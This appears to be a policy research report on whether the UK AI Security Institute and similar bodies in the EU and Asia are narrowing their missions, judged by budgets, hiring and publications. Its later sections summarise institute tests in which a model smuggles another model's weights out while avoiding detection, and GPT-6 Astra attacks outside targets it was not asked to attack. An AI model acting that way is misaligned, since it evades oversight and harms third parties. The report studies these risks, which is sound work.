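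A budget line this broad can hide a large cut. DSIT explains a change between Estimates if it exceeds both 10% and £10 million, or both 5% and £200 million, or if it is otherwise significant or unusual. The capital budget for the line that includes AI started 2025-26 at £250.5 million. If the institute's money is in that line, the department could have cut £25 million from the institute, more than a third of its allocation, without reaching the 10% threshold. The line fell by £12.2 million during the year, and DSIT gave no explanation. There is no reason to think the institute bore that loss, but the memorandum does not contain enough detail to rule it out.

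Actual spending figures have the same weakness. The NAO put the core department's spending on this line at £270 million in 2024-25, and DSIT put it at £198 million in 2025-26. This 27% fall could have come from broadband as easily as from AI.

Other documents supply some of the missing detail. DSIT's research allocation tables are the most useful because they give the institute its own row, though they show planned rather than actual spending. Members of Parliament can ask a minister in writing what the institute spent in a given year, and the answer goes on the public record. Tenders and calls for grant applications show what work a body wants to fund, which makes them the closest thing to a published breakdown of its budget by risk.

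The institute issued one such call soon after its renaming. According to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, it offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects. Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the fund would support research on resistance to misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and strengthening society against new threats. The institute was therefore still offering money for work on loss of control, and some work on societal resilience, after February 2025. This is decent evidence against a broad narrowing of its scope, but the fund equals less than 8% of the institute's 2025-26 allocation. The grants also pay outside researchers, so they don't show how the institute divides its own staff's time.

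### The British series

| Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding for the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor |
| 2025-26 | £66 million | Planned research allocation |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | Planned research allocation |
| Announced 24 October 2026 | £120 million more | Announced addition, no period given |

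The £100 million is a poor baseline because it was an opening sum for a new body, not a yearly budget. If the taskforce had spent it evenly over two years, the £66 million for 2025-26 would be a rise from £50 million a year. If the taskforce had spent it all in one year, £66 million would be a cut of about a third.

The yearly figures come from two DSIT tables, one of allocations for 2025-26 and one of plans up to 2029-30. Neither covers the baseline year for capacity, April 2024 to March 2025, which was the institute's first full financial year. The fall from £66 million to £60 million therefore shows only that the government planned to give the institute 9% less than in its second full year, and then to hold the sum flat.

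With inflation at 2% a year, a flat budget of £60 million would buy in 2029-30 what about £55 million bought in 2025-26, which is 16% less than the institute's 2025-26 allocation. By contrast, the same table shows DSIT's funding for the National Measurement System, which pays for the country's measurement standards, rising from £130 million to £145 million. The institute's share of the department's research money also falls, from about 0.48% in 2025-26 to 0.41% over the following four years, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same programmes.

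Until October 2026, then, the government was planning a modest capacity loss, even as the number of models to test kept growing.

The same £240 million has evidently been reported under two headings, so adding the two figures would count it twice. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in June 2025 as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the AI industry and the use of AI. In July 2026 DSIT described £240 million of "continued investment" as part of its £58.5 billion research budget for the four years to 2029-30. The £240 million excludes the £66 million for 2025-26, so the planned total over five years is £306 million.

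DSIT's spending chart doesn't show whether the institute spends what it is allocated. Spending can differ from plans, as it did for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate body that funds high-risk research. DSIT allocated the agency £184 million for 2025-26, but the chart lists £152 million, 17% less. Departmental totals are a bad substitute for figures on the institute itself. NAO found that DSIT spent £735.5 million less than its Estimate in 2024-25, but the largest cause was changes in exchange rates. The underspend on ordinary capital budgets, which include research, was £110.3 million, or less than 1%.

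The institute's move to the Cabinet Office makes its spending harder to track over time, because AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services moved at the same time, and a future budget line could easily combine all three. Departments can adjust for such changes, as DSIT did when it took over a government cyber security team in 2025 and recalculated its spending for the previous year as though the team had already been there. If the Cabinet Office does the same and gives the institute a separate figure, the institute's spending can still be compared with earlier years. Otherwise, a rise in the Cabinet Office's AI spending could come from other work, such as chatbots for civil servants.

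### How long will the £120 million last?

The government announced the largest change in the series four days before the Budget of October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute to fund AI testing, research and technical standards. The ministry did not specify how many years the sum covers, though it gave periods elsewhere in the package, such as £10 million "per year" for studying how AI will change jobs.

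The period makes a large difference to what the institute can do with the money:

| If the £120 million covers | Institute's planned budget |
| --- | --- |
| One year | £180 million in that year, £60 million in the others |
| The last three years of the settlement, 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £100 million a year |
| All four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £90 million a year |

In all three cases the four-year total is £360 million, an average of £90 million a year, 36% above the 2025-26 allocation. If the money falls within the settlement, it more than reverses the planned cut, and the level of funding would give little support to a claim that the government is running the institute down. But a single year at £180 million followed by a return to £60 million for two years would be a much weaker commitment than three years at £100 million, even though the totals are equal. The institute could spend a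 one-year increase on computing power and outside contracts, whereas steady funding would let it hire people and keep them.

The announcement also does not divide the money among risks. The institute could apply any of its testing, research and standards work to cyber attacks, loss of control or manipulation of public opinion. The increase is therefore compatible with a narrower focus, since a government that wanted much more security testing and nothing else would also raise the institute's budget.

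### The October package around the institute

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the amounts in the announcement. The government did not present the result as a total for the package.

| Item | £ million | Share of itemised total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | 27% |
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 19% |
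| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | 11% |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | 10% |
| **Four security items** | **415** | **67%** |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | 10% |
| Research and procurement | 60 | 10% |
| Local partnerships | 30 | 5% |
| AI Economics Institute (over three years) | 23 | 4% |
| Chip-design academy | 18 | 3% |
| AI challenge prize | 15 | 2% |
| **Other items** | **206** | **33%** |
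| **Total** | **621** | **100%** |

The institute receives 19% of the total and 29% of the security money. The other three security items come to £295 million, and none is mainly for evaluating AI models. The biosecurity money pays for detecting and monitoring biological threats and for medical countermeasures. The vulnerability centre is to use AI to find weak points in critical infrastructure, and the Cyber Shield is to use AI agents to defend against attacks.

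Whether the package "tilts toward security" depends partly on how one classifies the institute. HM Treasury lists it under "AI Security", which puts two thirds of the money in security. Counting the institute as a safety body instead gives 19% for safety, 48% for security and 33% for everything else. Security is the largest part either way, but a comparison with an earlier budget is valid only if the institute is classified the same way in both years.

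The security and industry categories also overlap. The £60 million for the Cyber Shield includes a £25 million fund for British AI and cyber security innovators, so more than 40% of that item also supports domestic companies. Moving that £25 million out of the security category would leave £390 million for security and £231 million for the rest.

*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), published on the day of the Budget, reported two further security items: £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in public services such as hospitals and schools. If neither was already in the earlier list, the itemised total rises to £685 million, including £479 million for security. The institute's share then falls to about 18% of the total and 25% of the security money. Koopman put the full package at more than £700 million, so even these shares are slightly too high.

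The new unit is small, but it matters because its task is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, which is close to the definition of loss of control. The British government is therefore paying for work on a risk that critics in February 2025 thought it had dropped. If the unit is separate from the institute, though, two bodies will be working on loss of control. A later decline in the institute's own spending on it might then reflect a transfer of work rather than a narrowing of the institute's mission, and the institute's budget alone would not show which.

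The biosecurity laboratory raises a different problem, because part of its support is not public money. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI and Anthropic will each provide up to £100 million in computing power, model access and technical help, according to EconoTimes. If both companies give the maximum, two thirds of the laboratory's resources will come from developers whose models the AI Security Institute tests. The laboratory is separate from the institute, so this is not evidence of drift at the institute. But contributions in kind can make an organisation dependent on companies without changing its public budget, so a complete check of any institute's finances should include free computing power and model credits.

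### Sovereign AI and the share of AI spending

The natural comparison for the institute is the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in November 2025 to invest in British AI companies, because both belonged to the same department and received money from the same settlement. Civil Service World reported that the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan included £240 million for the institute and up to £500 million for the unit. The institute received 12% of the plan's funding and just under half of the unit's maximum.

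In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, made up of the £500 million and a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This industrial support is nearly seven times the institute's £240 million. By leaving out the words "up to", the minister presented a maximum as a commitment. The minister's figure is separate from the £1.6 billion that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has committed to AI over four years (government release republished by UKPOL).

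The yearly Estimates show the same preference. For 2026-27, DSIT asked Parliament for £150.3 million more for its Digital Economy Unit, mainly for public AI computing and Sovereign AI, including shares in start-ups. This increase is two and a half times the institute's planned budget of £60 million. It is part of the broad Estimate line that includes AI, so anyone using that line to track safety spending would have seen a large rise in the year the institute's own allocation fell by £6 million.

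The October package then moved the ratio in the institute's favour, giving it £120 million and the Sovereign AI Fund £60 million. The institute's planned total rose from 48% to 64% of the fund's ceiling, and the wider sovereign AI figure fell from nearly seven times the institute's total to less than five times. These ratios are rough because the programmes may run for different periods, but they are inconsistent with the idea that the government has steadily diverted money from safety testing to industry.

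A low ratio in a single year is weak evidence of mission drift, because supercomputers and company shares cost far more than model evaluations. Company shares are also an asset the state may later sell, whereas money spent on testing cannot be recovered. A change in the ratio over several years is better evidence, because the difference in costs affects every year in much the same way.

Even a fall in the institute's share of government AI spending would mostly be evidence about the government. The institute would have been redirected toward industry only if its own money went to helping companies grow, and none of the published British figures shows that. They show that the institute's budget was falling slowly and then rose sharply, and that the government spends several times as much on domestic AI companies and hardware.

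### Where to look in the EU and Asia

The other seven bodies also sit inside larger organisations or programmes, so the host's total budget can mislead in the same way as DSIT's broad Estimate line. For each body, the useful comparison is between funding for evaluation or enforcement and the host's spending on promoting AI.

Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received its $50 million grant before it became the national AI safety institute, and the grant also pays for research that helps industry. Counting all of it as safety spending would therefore overstate Singapore's safety budget.

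The EU AI Office gets its operating money from a programme that also funds general digital development, so the programme's size doesn't show how much safety work the office does. Tenders are more informative, because a contract for outside evaluations has to describe the risks the contractor will test. If spending on the office's new sandbox grew while spending on investigations shrank, that would be a financial sign of what Mahoney and Thelen called conversion.

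A budget review can start with the accounts of the host agencies, ETRI in Korea and IPA in Japan. Japan's institute also works with many ministries, and any staff they lend and continue to pay would add to its capacity without appearing in its budget. India's institute assigns its projects to universities and companies, so a list of those projects would reveal more than the IndiaAI Mission's total budget, and would also show which risks the institute covers.

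A French budget line for INESIA could show at most the cost of coordination, while spending on testing would appear in the accounts of its four members. A first separate budget for the German institute might look like a sudden expansion even if it only moved staff and money that the cybersecurity office and the network regulator were already providing.

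## What do hiring and leadership appointments show?

Staff records can show part of what published budgets leave out about which risks a body works on, because a specialist in chemical weapons cannot easily switch to testing models for discrimination. A body whose remit lists eight risks may employ experts in only two. A minister can reword a mission quickly, but staffing changes slowly because an institute entering a new field has to find, pay and keep people who know it. The useful evidence is which teams grow or close, where the leaders come from, and whether the rules on pay and contracts let the body hire the people its remit needs.

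### Counting posts and coding advertisements

Many of the staffing figures that governments announce are plans. After a minister names a target, the posts must be funded and advertised, and someone may start work months later. Capacity increases only when they start, and a part-time recruit adds less than the headcount suggests.

Job advertisements appear earlier than headcounts and contain more detail, so they can give early warning of narrowing. An observer can collect every advertisement from the same months of two years and assign each post to a risk in the baseline document. A post that covers two risks counts as half a post for each. Lawyers, managers and general engineers need a separate category because they could work on anything, and staff who promote industry also need one. Two people should code the posts independently and compare results.

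The coders should read the duties in each vacancy and ignore the surrounding mission text. On the UK AI Security Institute's careers page, *We are now the AI Security Institute*, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving describes colleagues focused on "making AI and AGI go well" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), a description that could accompany any mix of vacancies.

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff, describes ten kinds of technology specialist. Six are general, such as software engineers and auditors. The other four involve particular risks. Security specialists would deal with model theft and AI-enabled cyber attacks, safety specialists with evaluations and alignment, sociotechnical specialists with harm to society, and "risk-area" specialists with loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks or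 manipulation. The call also lists fundamental rights. Nothing in it suggests narrowing, and all the posts are for enforcing the AI Act rather than supporting start-ups. But the Commission did not say how many people of each kind it wanted, so it could fill every technical post with a cyber specialist without breaking the terms of the call.

### Britain: more staff and three directors

The UK institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In July 2026 DSIT reported more than 100 technical staff. The technical team grew by roughly a tenth or more while the government was planning a slightly smaller yearly budget. This growth is evidence against a loss of capacity. Neither figure comes from the institute's first full year or shows which teams the new staff joined. The institute is known to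 have added a criminal misuse team in 2025. Hogarth, its chair, announced the team together with a "deepening partnership with the national security community", as UKAuthority reported.

The choice of director attracted more comment. In autumn 2025 the founding director, Oliver Ilott, became DSIT's interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a step toward security and defence and "away from safety". Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* more cautiously suggested that it reinforced an existing focus on national security and would probably strengthen ties with the intelligence agencies.

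The prediction about closer ties is reasonable. Beaumont presumably knew the people who hold classified information about attackers, and how to get the institute's findings to them. But his background is weak evidence of which risks he would drop. The institute had included cyber attacks and weapons among its priorities since 2023, and a government that wanted this work done well might have chosen him whether or not it planned to drop other work. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, he also led an AI research lab and sped up the responsible adoption of AI among intelligence agencies. That experience would equally have supported a prediction that the institute would turn toward promoting AI.

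Beaumont's record in the job is better evidence. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists exercises with national security partners among the year's achievements, but also a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, and new alignment research with Google DeepMind. Some of this work must have begun before he arrived, so it shows what he allowed to continue more than what he chose. The review also says the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise in February that the work would not change.

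Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, after less than a year. His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-standing government adviser on AI and investment who helped set up the institute and had earlier founded a start-up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer at the same time. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he headed safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. If ministers had wanted to turn the institute into an arm of the intelligence services, they would more naturally have chosen another intelligence officer than two people involved from the beginning. This weakens the conclusion that MLex drew from Beaumont's appointment.

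If a career in intelligence is a warning sign, a career at an AI company should be one too. Irving came from DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer until September 2026, had been governance lead at OpenAI. But few other employers offer experience in building the most advanced models, so a body that refused to hire from AI companies would struggle to test those models.

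How Leung divided her time matters more than where she came from. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would split her time between Downing Street and the institute when she became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. A year later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract investment. The institute's senior technologist had therefore spent part of her year on industrial policy. The institute lost some technical leadership as a result, but someone who understood its findings had direct access to the prime minister.

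Leung gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's Vice-Chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, probably the growth taskforce the government announced in July. A resignation for personal reasons is weak evidence of drift, especially when the person stays on in another role. A long vacancy would be stronger evidence, and the announcement said the prime minister would get a new adviser but did not mention a new chief technology officer. Leung's title does not show whether the taskforce role will bring warnings about risk into growth policy or draw one of the institute's leaders further into promoting AI.

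### The AI Office: planned posts and people at work

In May 2024 the Commission said the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, Transformer reported. By June 2026 it had "more than 140", including over 40 in the safety unit, commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office therefore reached its announced opening size up to two years late and probably missed its end-of-2025 target of 160.

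The total includes people who promote AI, since one of the office's six units is called "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The combined staff of the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit is a better measure of enforcement capacity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* put that figure at 71 in August 2026, about half of the office. The office's larger remit took effect that month, so 71 is also a convenient baseline for judging later changes in capacity.

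If the European Commission fills all 40 of the posts it has advertised for 2027 and nobody leaves, the two units will have 111 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that they needed at least 200. The 40 posts are far from certain, because they depend on the EU's 2027 budget and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The contracts last one year at first and six at most, so an investigator who learns the job on an early case may have left before a later one.

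Virkkunen also said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That could be a sign of a narrowing focus, but there is no earlier breakdown to compare it with. She also had good reason to stress cyber skills, because she was answering a question prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model, which is known for its hacking abilities.

The office's most significant vacancies were in senior posts. Applications for a lead scientific adviser to evaluate general-purpose AI models closed in December 2024. Transformer found the post still empty in autumn 2025, after the rules on such models had taken effect on 2 August, and the safety unit had no head either. The European Commission lists two advisers in the office's structure, but this does not show whether anyone holds the posts. Slow recruitment explains the delay better than a loss of interest in safety, because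 the office had meanwhile hired 27 technology specialists and attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK institute. Even so, the office spent most of a year preparing to supervise the largest AI developers without a lead scientific adviser.

### Pay rules and the German company proposal

The AI Office recently advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Transformer also reported that hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. The UK institute can pay more than the usual civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two AI Office employees moved to the UK institute in 2025.

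Germany has not yet decided which model to follow. Its digital minister wants world-class experts, but Pralle and colleagues warn that ordinary public-sector pay may not attract them. They cite an industry estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45% since 2023. A further obstacle is the Besserstellungsverbot, a rule that stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees.

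Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government. Public-sector pay agreements would not bind a company in the same way as an authority. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, a GmbH whose own statute lets it decide for itself to exceed the pay limit when it has compelling reasons. The institute would also need a similar exemption. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get comparable freedom, but the British example suggests that it could, since the UK institute pays above the usual scale from inside a ministry.

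Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of the German digital industry, although the association expects the institute's mission, agility and technical quality to attract people more than its salaries. It wants the government to recruit a technical head with an international reputation first, and to release money only as top specialists join. This funding condition would stop the institute from filling posts with whoever was available, but it could also deter good candidates, who may not leave secure jobs for an institute that gets its money only after they arrive. Bitkom also wants the institute to stay out of consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. Such an institute would have little reason to hire experts on discrimination.

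If the German institute opens with ordinary pay and cannot recruit, it will be weak from the start. If it instead receives an exemption from ordinary pay rules and a later government withdraws that exemption, that would be a clear early sign that the institute is losing capacity.

### Japan and Korea

In December 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told ministers to expand the Japan AI Safety Institute toward 200 people, on a par with Britain's institute. The Japanese institute then had 35 staff, 20 of them full-time, according to its recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025).

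The official roadmap is more modest than the prime minister's target of 200 staff. Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft from April, set goals of 60 staff in the fiscal year to March 2027 and 100 two years later, but gave no date for reaching 200. It counted 31 current staff, including people with other jobs at IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The fall from 35 may only reflect a different way of counting. However, the government's draft AI plan had called for an "immediate" doubling in December, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, and this had not happened by April.

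To speed things up, Japan's Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend 13 officials for one to two years. The request is unusually easy to code because it divides them by task:

| Task | Officials requested |
| --- | --- |
| Safety guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance, data quality, certification | 5 |
| Running the organisation | 3 |
| AI security and national security | 3 |
| Work with foreign institutes | 1 |
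| Surveys of AI use, including improper use | 1 |

Takaichi had justified the expansion by the need for AI security, yet fewer than a quarter of these posts were for security. Those posts also add work that the institute had not been doing. Japan's Cabinet Office admitted that the institute lacked the people and money to evaluate models itself or to check them for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The institute started weak and is trying to catch up, so it has little earlier capacity to lose.

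The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed three teams in its July 2026 presentation, down from seven in the December guide. Security still had its own team, but standards, frameworks, international work and practical applications no longer did. The seven teams had shared 35 people, an average of five each, so the institute more likely merged small teams than changed its mission. Its working groups on health care and robotics also continued. The executive team grew from three members to five, but the July presentation gives no total headcount to compare with the goal of 60.

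Companies can also lend staff to the Japan AI Safety Institute. Under the institute's guide, a full-time secondee spends a day each month back at the employer, reporting on the work and finding out what the company needs. The employer cannot bid for contracts on projects its secondee works on, but can bid for others. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. These arrangements create conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence that anyone has acted on them. A rising share of secondees from AI developers would be a more worrying sign of redirection toward industry than the director's two jobs.

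In Korea the shortage is in evaluation. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reported figures from the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon showing that the national institute had only six technical evaluators in September 2026. Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compared the six with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, but the British number probably includes administrators and policy staff. Counting only Britain's 100 or so technical staff reduces the gap from about 33 to 1 to about 17 to 1, which is still large.

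The Korean institute employs more people than its six evaluators. About 30 of its researchers attended a January 2026 workshop with American officials on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). If it still has at least that many researchers, evaluators make up at most a fifth of them. According to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization*, one of its three sections handles evaluation and another handles policy, international cooperation and national security risks. The institute was already short of staff when it opened, so having six evaluators is evidence of drift only if it once had more evaluators.

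## What do published evaluations and research show?

Publications are the closest public evidence of what an AI safety body's staff do. They can help show whether the British institute had done much work on bias before the government excluded the subject in February 2025, and whether it kept publishing after Kyle told Parliament that Britain would share the research with "our allies". Neither point is clear from the British remit texts.

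### Coding publications by risk

If a body's work narrows, some class of risk should become rare in its output or disappear. To test for this, an observer assigns every publication in a sample to a class and compares the counts from different periods. The observer has to fix the classes before starting, since anyone who adjusts them along the way can produce almost any trend. Six classes cover the risks and purposes in dispute:

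| Class | Subject of the publication |
| --- | --- |
| Cyber | What AI can do for people who attack or defend computer systems |
| Chemical and biological | Whether AI helps people to make dangerous agents, and how to prevent it |
| Loss of control and alignment | Whether AI systems act against instructions, deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves, and how to prevent it |
| Persuasion and societal effects | How AI affects beliefs, elections, relationships, schools or critical sectors |
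| Bias and rights | Discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights |
| Adoption or industry support | How to spread the use of AI or help companies to sell it |

The coder reads the title and summary of each publication and gives it one class, or leaves it unassigned if it covers several classes or none. A hacking test belongs under cyber if a person tells the model to attack a network, and under loss of control if the model attacks something that nobody asked it to attack.

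Two common subjects fit none of the six classes, so each has its own row in the count. The first is fraud and child sexual abuse images, which are crimes but not attacks on computers. The second is safeguards, such as filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, which can protect against any kind of misuse. Adding either subject to the cyber class would inflate that class's total.

### Ninety-seven British posts

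The sample includes all 97 posts listed on the AI Security Institute's blog index from 5 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. The periods divide on 14 February 2025, the day the institute was renamed, and again a year later. The second division separates out the first year under the new name, because much of what the institute published in the early months of that year must have begun under the old one.

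| Class | Year before renaming | First year after | Next eight months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Chemical and biological | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Persuasion and societal effects | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Bias and rights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption or industry support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Crime other than hacking | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 5 | 1 |
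| Unassigned (general methods, several risks, news) | 19 | 14 | 12 |
| **Total** | **25** | **33** | **39** |

The institute published more in the eight months to October 2026 than in either of the two earlier periods, each about a year long.

No post in any period mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The institute's first technical results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and the effectiveness of safeguards. Some work on bias may appear within longer posts or in projects the institute funded. But if the institute had run a substantial programme of bias testing, the title or summary of at least one of the 25 posts before the renaming would probably have mentioned it. This supports Kyle's claim that the work would not change much. It also means that the institute had published little or nothing on one of its stated priorities in the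 15 months before ministers dropped that priority.

Work on persuasion and societal effects made up 8% of posts before the AI Security Institute was renamed, 12% in the following year and 8% after that. The February 2025 press release did not mention psychological harm or effects on democracy, but the institute later studied both. When it introduced its Societal Resilience Team in July 2025, its examples included chatbots that had influenced young people toward self-harm and AI tools that undermined learning in schools. In September 2025, it published research on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters.

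One possible warning sign is that none of the latest 18 posts, published after 8 June 2026, is about persuasion or societal effects. Seven of the 72 posts since the renaming are about these topics. If the 72 posts were in random order, the latest 18 would include none of those seven about 12% of the time. That is too likely for the gap to count as evidence of narrowing, but another six months without such a post would be harder to dismiss.

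The clearest change is an increase in cyber posts, which began more than a year after the institute started calling itself a security institute. All nine cyber posts since the renaming date from March 2026 or later. If a minister had ordered the institute in February 2025 to concentrate on cyber attacks, the increase would probably have started sooner.

Loss of control's lead over cyber depends partly on how the posts are coded. Four of the 18 posts on loss of control since the renaming concern models that cheated or attacked outside targets during cyber tests. Moving those four to cyber would leave 14 posts on loss of control and 13 on cyber. Two more posts, about agents in sandboxes (closed test environments), could also move, which would put cyber ahead by 15 to 12. Loss of control remains a large part of the output in each case.

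The index also omits four posts from the sampled period that appear in a copy of the UK AISI's blog feed, which runs to April 2026. Including them would add one cyber post and one alignment post to the first year after the renaming, and two pieces of organisational news.

The only post classed under adoption reports a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity. A coder could reasonably class it as a societal effect instead, which would leave no posts under adoption. Outsiders have urged the institute to do more for industry. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) want it to help British companies that test and certify AI become trusted suppliers, partly by setting requirements for government contracts. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the institute's current remit and need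 "a conscious political decision". If ministers openly made that decision, the change would be reform, but if such work appeared on the blog without it, that would be a sign of redirection.

### The main British outputs

The Frontier AI Trends Report of 18 December 2025 summarises two years of testing. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Beaumont. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* lists the main results:

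- Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about 50% of the time in 2025, up from under 9% in 2023. One model completed an expert-level task for the first time.
- The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.
- Models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from below 5% two years earlier.
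- In biology and chemistry, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on knowledge tests and helped non-experts to succeed at laboratory work.
- The time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system.

The government presented these as results from controlled tests rather than an assessment of real-world risk. The report also covers early signs of autonomy and subjects beyond security. The Guardian's headline on the day of its release was about the AI Security Institute's finding that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support.

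Two weeks earlier, the journal *Science* had published the institute's study *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 people talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers measured how much people's opinions changed. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

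The AI Security Institute has also funded alignment research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By February 2026 it had chosen 60 projects, and new partners had brought the total funding to £27 million. That total, which is not all public money, is more than five times the £5 million research fund the institute opened soon after its renaming.

In May 2025 the AI Security Institute described a benchmark of 50 tasks that test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate task and avoiding detection.

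Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, Britain's AISI tested whether the model would attack outside targets when told only to complete a cyber evaluation. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real could be harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outside targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such behaviour.

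The cyber result of 1 December 2026 comes from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. The institute built a series of ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The designers deliberately planted no way into the hardest range, Zero Energy, according to the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra broke in on 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

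The test conditions in the UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) favoured the models. The testers said they had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large jump in ability between models from the same company. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168.

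### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's most prominent publication so far is the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, signed by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They warned that AI might improve faster than people's means of supervising it, which could lead to serious harm, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

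They argue that as AI companies use AI to do more of the work of building new models, development could speed up while people become less able to check it. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the letter's evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That figure is self-reported, but the institute also cited its own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra.

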